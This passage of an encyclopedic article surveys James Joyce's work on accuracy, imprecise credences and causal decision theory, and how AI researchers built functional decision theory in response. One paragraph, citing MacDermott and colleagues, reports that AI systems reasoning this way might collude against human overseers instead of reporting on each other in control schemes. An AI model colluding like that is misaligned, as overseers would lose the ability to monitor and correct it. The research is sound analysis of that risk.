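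For questions of pure accuracy he favoured the Brier score, which is the average squared error and is named after a meteorologist. One of its attractions is that it is the sum of two quantities, the error in calibration and the failure to separate truths from falsehoods. In the example of the four claims, the person who gives everything 0.5 scores 0 for the first and 0.25 for the second. The other person scores 0.0025 and 0, so her total error is much lower, as it should be.

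### Accuracy and evidence

Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson published a different objection in 2012, which Fitelson calls an "evidentialist" worry in his slides *Round Table on Coherence (Part II)*. Suppose you know that a biased coin has a 0.2 chance of landing heads, and your credences are 0.2 in heads and 0.7 in tails. If you measure inaccuracy by squared error, the coherent credences that are more accurate than yours however the coin lands all give heads about 0.25. But your evidence supports 0.2. If you keep that and raise your credence in tails to 0.8, your error is larger if the coin lands heads (1.28 rather than 1.13). So you seem to have to ignore your evidence to adopt coherent credences that are certain to be more accurate.

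Joyce's defenders have a good answer to this case. If the chance of heads is 0.2, the chance of tails is 0.8, so your credence of 0.7 in tails already conflicts with the evidence. The accuracy argument shows that your present credences are defective, but it doesn't require you to adopt the ones that beat them in accuracy, so you can move to 0.2 and 0.8 instead. The answer is weaker when the evidence isn't about chances. Someone might think that a few rumours support a credence of 0.2 in a claim without supporting 0.8 in its negation, and replying that the rumours must support both assumes the laws of probability.

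Joyce and Weatherson (2019), in *Accuracy and the Imps*, address a related objection from Selim Berker, who argued that gains elsewhere never justify making one belief less accurate. They imagine a forecaster, Bojan, with credences of 0.4 in rain and 0.4 in no rain. Moving to 0.5 and 0.5 would cut his average squared error from 0.26 to 0.25, but it would make one of the two credences less accurate. If Berker is right, Bojan may refuse to move. Joyce and Weatherson think he should move, and suspect that Berker's principle would undermine every argument for the laws of probability, though a sceptic about those laws could accept that result.

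The imp's offer of ten true beliefs for one false one is based on a case by Hilary Greaves. Emily can see a child in front of her, and ten more are in a summerhouse. If she believes what she sees, each of the ten has a 50% chance of coming out to play. If she manages to be certain that there is no child in front of her, all ten will come out, and she can be certain of that too. Her total squared error over the eleven claims, one about each child, is 2.5 if she believes what she sees and 1 if she accepts the offer. But when Joyce and Weatherson counted every claim that can be built from the eleven, her average squared error was about 0.25 if she refused and 0.5 if she accepted, which is the worst score coherent credences can get.

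They gave an independent reason for counting the extra claims. Ankita forecasts a 75% chance of a storm on Wednesday and a 25% chance that it will come on Thursday instead. Bojan forecasts no storm at all, and it comes on Thursday. If you score only the claims about each day, Ankita's squared error is 1.125 and Bojan's is 1, so Bojan does better, although Ankita was right that a storm was coming. If you also score the claim that there will be no storm, her error is still 1.125 but his rises to 2.

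Their result covers only bribes that require certainty in a completely specific falsehood. If raising your credence in one claim from 0.9 to 0.91, against the evidence, could make a second claim certain to be true, your accuracy would improve. Joyce and Weatherson gave some reasons to doubt that such a bribe is possible or that their view endorses taking it, but didn't claim to have settled the matter.

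### When the evidence is thin

The accuracy argument represents each credence by a single number, which Joyce called a "useful fiction" in 1998. In papers from 2005 and 2010, he argued that thin evidence often does not support any particular number.

Some differences in the amount of evidence are easy to represent with precise credences. Whether a coin has landed heads in 5 of 10 tosses or 500 of 1,000, your credence that the next toss will land heads should be about 0.5. If the next ten tosses all land heads, then on a standard rule for learning from tosses, your credence rises to 0.73 in the first case but only 0.505 in the second. Joyce used the term "resilience" for this kind of stability under new evidence.

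But suppose you know nothing about the coin's bias. If you treat every bias as equally likely, your credence in heads is 1/2, your credence in two heads in a row is 1/3, and after seeing one head your credence in another is 2/3. If you are sure the coin is fair, the numbers are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/2. Joyce objected that total ignorance doesn't support either set of credences. He proposed modelling your beliefs with the set of all probability functions that your evidence leaves open.

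The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* compares imprecise belief to a committee whose members each have precise credences. You definitely hold only the opinions that all the members share. When you learn something, members who gave it zero probability leave, and the rest update in the usual way.

### White's coin puzzle

Roger White argued that this model gives absurd results. Suppose you know little about a claim, so your committee's credences in it range from 0.1 to 0.8. Jack knows whether the claim is true. He paints over a fair coin, then writes the claim on one side and its negation on the other, putting the true one on the heads side. He tosses the coin, and you see the claim facing up.

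You now know that the coin landed heads if and only if the claim is true. So a committee member with a credence of 0.8 in the claim must also have 0.8 in heads, and a member with 0.1 must have 0.1. Your credence in heads was exactly 0.5, and now it ranges from 0.1 to 0.8. If the negation had landed facing up, your credence would range from 0.2 to 0.9. You can therefore foresee that looking at the coin will make you less definite about how it landed, whichever side you see. White thought this plainly wrong, since the coin is fair and you can't tell whether the words on it are true.

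Joyce replied in 2010 that the range leaves out part of the state of belief. Seeing the claim is evidence for heads to a member whose credence in the claim is 0.8, but evidence against heads to one whose credence is 0.1. What you see is therefore relevant, but you can't tell whether it supports heads. Every member's original credence of 0.5 in heads is the average of the two credences that member might end up with, such as 0.8 and 0.2. In White's own version, you know nothing about the claim, and your credence in heads spreads to the full range from 0 to 1 whichever side you see. Joyce held that the two resulting states still differ, because members whose credence in heads rises in one case have a lower credence in the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise warns that ranges leave out information about what a person believes.

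This shows that the model is consistent, but looking at the coin can still put you at a practical disadvantage. Before looking, you would accept a bet that wins $15 on heads and loses $10 on tails, since its expected value is $2.50. Afterwards, its expected value ranges from −$7.50 to $10, depending on the committee member, and you may turn it down.

### Elga's two bets

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp*, argued against Joyce and others that there is no satisfactory rule for acting on imprecise credences. Suppose your credences in a claim H range from 0.1 to 0.8, and someone offers you two bets, one right after the other.

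| | If H | If not H | Worth at credence 0.1 | Worth at credence 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A | −$10 | +$15 | $12.50 | −$5 |
| Bet B | +$15 | −$10 | −$7.50 | $10 |
| Both | +$5 | +$5 | $5 | $5 |

On a permissive rule, you may decline any bet that some members of your committee oppose. You may therefore decline A and then B, giving up a guaranteed $5. Someone with a precise credence would always want at least one of the bets, because A is worth taking at any credence below 0.6 and B at any credence above 0.4.

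A defender of Joyce can point out that every member prefers taking both bets to taking neither, so you should not refuse both if they are offered together. If they are offered one at a time, you can plan ahead and decline A only if you intend to take B. Elga objects to this sort of answer because, once A has gone, B is exactly the bet it would have been if nobody had offered you A, so it is hard to see why you should now be obliged to take it.

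Joyce's 1998 paper suggests another response. If a certain loss does not in itself show that incoherent beliefs are defective, then giving up a certain $5 does not show that imprecise beliefs are defective. Elga's bets would then be a problem for the theory of choice but not for the theory of belief. The practical difference between precise and imprecise credences may also be limited. *Ambiguous Decisions in Bayesianism and Imprecise Probability*, an article from the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, notes that people with either kind generally come to behave alike as evidence accumulates.

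### Can imprecise credences be accurate?

If bets can't settle the question, Joyce's other work suggests asking which kind of credence is more accurate. In *Scoring Imprecise Credences*, Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler (2016) argue that he cannot both treat accuracy as the standard of rational belief and accept imprecise credences. They rely on a theorem by Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane that no measure of accuracy is "strictly proper" for imprecise credences. Under a strictly proper measure, anyone with rational beliefs expects them to be more accurate than any alternative. Squared error is such a measure for precise credences.

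The difficulty arises even with a single claim. A precise credence of 0.5 has a squared error of 0.25 whether the claim is true or false. Suppose an imprecise credence, say from 0.2 to 0.8, also gets the same inaccuracy score in both cases. If that score is 0.25 or more, the precise credence does at least as well whatever happens, so accuracy gives you no reason to be imprecise. If the score is below 0.25, the imprecise credence is certain to be more accurate than 0.5, so it would be irrational to have a credence of 0.5 that a fair coin will land heads. Similar reasoning applies if the imprecise credence scores differently in the two cases.

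Miriam Schoenfield similarly concluded in 2017 that considerations of accuracy do not favour imprecise credences over precise ones. Urbaniak accepts Schoenfield's theorem but thinks it covers too few claims. He argues that once people also have opinions about how often claims of a certain kind are true, there are clear cases in which the precise person is less accurate. Someone with a credence of 0.5 in each of a thousand claims may be nearly certain that about half of them are true, and may be badly wrong. But she would be that confident only if she treated the claims as more or less independent. She could have the same 0.5 in each and still think every proportion of true claims equally likely, so precision alone doesn't commit her to the mistake.

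Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler would weaken the requirement that a rational person expect their own state of belief to be strictly more accurate than every alternative. Joyce would rather give up the assumption that a single number can measure the accuracy of an imprecise state. The theorem then no longer applies to imprecise credences, but there may be no answer to whether they are more accurate than precise ones. In 1998 Joyce had already shown how to keep part of the accuracy argument. If no member of your committee is coherent, then every way of making your opinions precise leaves them less accurate than they could be. This is a reason to have at least one coherent member, which a committee of one can satisfy.

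## How AI researchers came to cite him

In early 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky quoted a long passage from Joyce's 1999 book in a blog post about Newcomb's problem. The passage defends taking both boxes, even though people who do so end up poor. Yudkowsky thought the defence failed. Over the next decade he and his colleagues tried to build a theory that could replace Joyce's, and they also borrowed some of his mathematics.

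### "Why aren't you rich?"

In the version of the problem that Joyce used, a psychologist stops you on a Monday and offers you $1,000. The previous Friday, he put $1,000,000 in your bank account if he predicted that you would refuse the offer, and nothing if he predicted that you would accept. He has been right about 199 of the 200 people he has tested. Irene refuses the offer and is a millionaire, while Rachel, a causal decision theorist, accepts it and has $1,000.

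Irene asks Rachel why she isn't rich. Rachel answers that the psychologist never expected her to refuse, so the million was never in her account. The most she could get was $1,000, and she got it. Irene asks whether Rachel wishes she were the refusing type, and Rachel says she does. Irene takes this as an admission that refusing was smarter. Rachel disagrees. In Joyce's words, she is "wishing for Irene's options, not sanctioning her choice", because people of Irene's type had a million in the bank before the psychologist spoke to them, and they too would have gained by taking the extra $1,000.

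Yudkowsky's post, *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, gives this exchange in full and then rejects Rachel's last step. He argued that you can reasonably envy someone's genes, but that Rachel envies Irene only for a choice Rachel was also free to make. His advice was "Just do the act you envy." He agreed that Rachel could complain about a predictor who rewarded only people who chose by some odd method, such as picking the alphabetically last option. But Newcomb's predictor rewards anyone who will leave the $1,000 behind, whatever their reasons.

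Rachel can reply that she did not have the choice he describes on Monday, because her account was already empty and refusing would have left her with nothing. The two sides disagree about whether being "the refusing type" is part of what she decides on Monday or, like a gene, part of her situation. Yudkowsky conceded that his post was not a knockdown argument against causal decision theory.

He also had a practical reason to care. Causal decision theorists agree that if you could bind yourself before the prediction to take only one box, you should, because that would cause the predictor to put the million in it. People find it hard to bind themselves, but a program that can rewrite its own code can do it easily. An AI designed to take both boxes would change itself into one that takes only one, if it foresaw the problem in time. Rachel could accept this, since rewriting the code beforehand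 brings about the million and refusing the $1,000 afterwards does not. Still, it gives a designer a reason to look for a rule that the AI would have no reason to change.

### Timeless decision theory

Yudkowsky again quoted Joyce's passage about Rachel and Irene in *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010), a paper he wrote for the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He called an agent "reflectively inconsistent" if she wishes she had a different method of making decisions. He argued that Rachel fits this description, but that "for some reason Joyce does not think this is a problem."

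Such a wish is not always a sign of irrationality. If a superintelligence will kill your daughter unless you choose between two boxes by alphabetical order, you have every reason to wish you were someone who chooses that way. Yudkowsky therefore limited his test to "decision-determined" problems, where the outcome depends on what the agent is disposed to choose but not on how she reaches the choice. Newcomb's problem qualifies, as long as the predictor treats people who toss a coin like everyone else. (Nozick's original predictor left the box empty for them.)

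Yudkowsky granted that no rule beats causal decision theory when the outcome depends only on what the agent has actually done. In Newcomb's problem the outcome also depends on a prediction made before the agent chooses, which is why causal theorists call the winnings a poor test of Rachel's choice.

Yudkowsky rejected evidential decision theory's answer in a case he called Newcomb's Soda. You unknowingly drink one of two sodas before choosing an ice cream. One soda gives you an unconscious desire for chocolate and wins you $1,000,000. The other gives you an unconscious desire for vanilla and wins nothing. Eating vanilla earns you $1,000. In earlier trials, 90% of the people who chose each flavor had drunk the soda that creates a desire for it. On evidential reasoning, chocolate is worth $900,000 and vanilla $101,000. Yudkowsky thought you should eat vanilla, as a causal theorist would, because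 which soda you drank did not depend on any prediction about you.

He tried both problems on four friends. Three would take one box in Newcomb's problem, and all three settled on vanilla, though one first said chocolate. Four friends are a small sample, but their answers show that this combination, which neither standard theory allows, appeals to some people.

Timeless decision theory is meant to give both answers. It treats a decision as the output of an abstract computation, which a good predictor may also have carried out. In 2009 Wei Dai, another participant in these discussions, proposed a related approach called updateless decision theory. An agent following it chooses the best overall plan for responding to whatever she might observe, and sticks to the plan even if she sees something that makes another act look better.

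### Functional decision theory

MIRI introduced functional decision theory, its proposal for a general-purpose theory of choice, in *New paper* (2017), an announcement on its website. Yudkowsky and Soares set the theory out at length in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017). An agent who follows it asks which output of her decision procedure would have the best results, wherever that procedure is run. They compare her and the predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the world. Neither calculator affects the other, but if both work, they must give the same answer to 6288 + 1048.

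In the notation used earlier for Joyce's theory, the change is small:

- Joyce: V(A) = P(S₁ supposing A) × u(A, S₁) + …
- Functional: V(A) = P(S₁ supposing that my procedure outputs A) × u(A, S₁) + …

Because Joyce's representation theorem leaves open what kind of supposition to use, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that it covers their theory as well.

In Newcomb's problem, if we suppose that the procedure outputs "one box", it is 99% likely that the predictor foresaw this and put the million in the box. The calculation then matches the evidential one and favours taking one box. But where a gene causes both smoking and cancer, whether the agent has the gene does not depend on a prediction of the agent's choice. Supposing that the procedure outputs "smoke" leaves the chance of cancer unchanged, so the agent smokes.

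Functional decision theory also gives a different answer from Joyce's in a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of yourself, a case similar to the twin case he and Gibbard discussed in 1998. If you and your copy both cooperate, you get $1,000,000 each. If both defect, you get $1,000 each. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. A causal decision theorist reasons that defecting earns her $1,000 more whatever the copy does, so she and her copy both defect and get $1,000 each. A functional decision theorist reasons that the copy's procedure will output whatever hers does, so she compares $1,000,000 with $1,000 and cooperates.

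Unlike people, software can be copied exactly. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, point out that other agents can duplicate or inspect an AI system's code or weights, so AI systems may often meet copies and good predictors of themselves. They also see a danger in cooperation between AI systems. Some proposals for controlling AI use several systems to police each other and rely on each one having an incentive to report the others, but systems that reasoned like the functional decision theorist might collude against their human overseers instead.

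Yudkowsky and Soares use the example of a blackmail letter to distinguish their functional decision theory from evidential decision theory. You have heard a rumour that termites have done $1,000,000 of damage to your house. An honest predictor who knows whether the rumour is true sends you a letter asking for $1,000. She explains that she sends it only if there are no termites and you will pay, or if there are termites and you won't. On evidential reasoning you should pay, because paying is a sure sign that you have no termites. But paying does not get rid of termites, so causal and functional theorists both refuse.

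An evidential theorist can avoid paying if she starts out certain that she will refuse. Yudkowsky and Soares cite Joyce in support here, crediting a 2007 paper of his with the point that a theory can't be the correct account of rational choice if it works only when someone has first convinced the agent that she will do the right thing.

| | Newcomb's problem | Same, but you can see the million | Exact copy | Termite letter |
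|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect | Refuse |
| Evidential | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate | Pay |
| Functional | One box | One box | Cooperate | Refuse |

The functional theorist leaves the $1,000 behind even when she can see the million because, if her procedure took both boxes on seeing the million, the predictor would probably have left that box empty.

Yudkowsky and Soares return to Joyce's defence of Rachel with a new argument. They grant that the defence has some force against an evidential theorist, who would also give up harmless smoking, but not against someone who takes one box and smokes. Even a causal theorist treats the two cases differently if she can make a binding promise in advance. She would gladly promise to take one box, because that would cause the predictor to put the million in it, but she would not promise to give up smoking, because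 that would do nothing for her health.

They report that in a private conversation in 2015 Joyce accepted the consequence that a rational person's choices can be inconsistent over time. His remark was about rational choice in general, and in describing it they attribute no view about AI to him.

### Staying in Damascus

Levinstein and Soares published *Cheating Death in Damascus*, a paper on functional decision theory, in the *Journal of Philosophy* in 2020, three years after MIRI announced the paper. They take Joyce's equilibrium account as the leading causal treatment of the problem in which Death has predicted where you will go.

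*Cheating Death in Damascus* uses a version of the problem in which your life is worth $1,000 and fleeing to Aleppo costs $1. At equilibrium you are 50.05% confident that you will stay, and Joyce permits either choice. Levinstein and Soares object that you may pay $1 to flee even though you are sure to die in Aleppo.

On the functional approach, the problem is easy. If your procedure outputs "flee", Death will be in Aleppo, and if it outputs "stay", he will be in Damascus. You die either way, so you stay and save the dollar.

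Yudkowsky and Soares describe a follower of Joyce as choosing at random, with the equilibrium probabilities. That is not Joyce's view, but their objection doesn't depend on this mistake, because it is bad enough if his theory permits you to waste the dollar. A causal theorist will answer that Death is already in one city or the other, and that if he is in Damascus, the dollar would save your life. This answer is hard to accept when you are certain that Death will not be in Damascus if you flee.

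### The defence of causal theory

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal, which rejected it. In 2018 he published his objections as *On Functional Decision Theory*. He thinks some of the theory's advice, particularly about blackmail, is "insane".

Yudkowsky and Soares had imagined a blackmailer who knows a secret that would cost you $1,000,000 if it came out. She demands $1,000, but only from people she predicts will pay. Suppose she is wrong about 0.09% of the people who would refuse. People who would refuse then lose $900 on average, while people who would pay lose $1,000. A functional decision theorist therefore refuses, even after receiving the demand and knowing that refusing will cost $1,000,000. If the error rate were above 0.1%, the theorist would pay. Schwarz replies that once you have received the demand, you can no longer choose not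 to be blackmailed. He admits that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises.

Schwarz also disputes the claim that functional decision theorists do better, because among people who have already received the demand, those who pay lose far less. People known to refuse do receive fewer demands over a lifetime. He agrees that an engineer designing an agent should consider these lifetime results, but he does not think they settle what is rational for someone facing a particular choice.

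In another of his cases, having children would make you miserable, but you would rather exist than not. Your father probably faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory's recommendation were not to have children, you would probably not exist, so under the theory you should have them and be miserable. Yudkowsky and Soares claim an advantage for the theory only in "fair" problems, where the outcome depends solely on the agent's behaviour in that problem. They could call this case unfair because it depends on what your father did. But the outcome of the copy prisoner's dilemma depends on what the copy does, so they would need to explain why that case is fair.

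Schwarz doubts that Joyce's theorem applies to the new theory. The theorem requires that your credences stay coherent when you suppose something, and that supposing an act makes you certain of it. But functional decision theorists have to suppose that a mathematical procedure gives an output it does not give. That is like supposing that 6288 + 1048 is 3159, which is hard to do coherently while still believing the rest of arithmetic. In the blackmail case, supposing that the procedure outputs "refuse" also makes it likely that no demand arrives, in which case there is nothing to refuse. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that they have no general method for working out what would follow from a different output, and without one they have not shown that Joyce's theorem applies.

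Schwarz himself suggests that a designer keep the decision rule and change what the agent cares about. Suppose two copies of an agent each face a year in prison if both stay silent and five years if both confess. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other gets ten years. A selfish causal reasoner confesses. One who cares equally about both copies counts two years in total if both stay silent and ten in every other case, so staying silent is never worse than confessing and may be much better. This change works for the prisoner's dilemma, but the agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, a situation Schwarz thinks almost never arises.

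### Joyce's definitions and causal graphs

Some later work uses Joyce's concepts without adopting his theory. Barnett's Oxford thesis on artificial agents, *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, takes its definition of a decision problem from Joyce's 1999 book: a set of acts, a set of outcomes and a set of states, which describe whatever is outside the agent's control. Barnett notes that decision theorists disagree about how far that control extends. He keeps the causal theory's idea of dependence but applies it to the agent's policy rather than to a single act, so predictions and simulations of the agent count as depending on her.

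Barnett prefers to do the calculations with Judea Pearl's causal graphs, in which arrows run from causes to effects. He cites a 2010 paper by Joyce for the claim that the main versions of causal decision theory give the same numbers once you have described the causal situation correctly. This makes it easier for AI researchers to treat Joyce's theory as a calculation on a graph.

MacDermott and colleagues do this for all three theories. Their graph of Newcomb's problem has one node for the decision, D, and another for the rule that produces it, D̃. Arrows run from the rule to the decision and, through the predictor's method, to the prediction. The theories differ in how they calculate expected utility:

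- Evidential: E[U | D = d]. The agent treats the decision as something she has learned, and infers from it what the rule and the prediction probably are.
- Causal: E[U | do(D = d)]. She imagines setting the decision from outside, which cuts the arrow from the rule, so the prediction stays as it was.
- Functional: E[U | do(D̃ = d̃)]. She imagines setting the rule, which changes both the decision and the prediction.

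Evidential and causal agents also take account of what they have observed, but functional agents do not. MacDermott and colleagues show that this is why a functional agent takes one box when she can see the million. A causal theorist who chose a rule and ignored her observations would also take one box, without any idea of mathematical dependence. That idea is needed in the copy prisoner's dilemma, because changing one copy's rule has no physical effect on the other's. Functional decision theory therefore departs from Joyce in two ways, and someone could accept one without the other.

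In his August 2026 defence of causal decision theory, Neal cites Joyce's book as a standard source for the view. Neal's standard problem involves human choosers, but he also argues that someone who might be a simulation should take one box. That argument clearly applies to software, because a predictor can run a program in advance to see what it will do. Neal adds that choosing at random may be best if simulations are somewhat unreliable and the predictor runs several.

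The same uncertainty does not give a causal reasoner a reason to cooperate with a copy. Whichever copy she is, defecting still gets her $1,000 more and does not affect what the other does.
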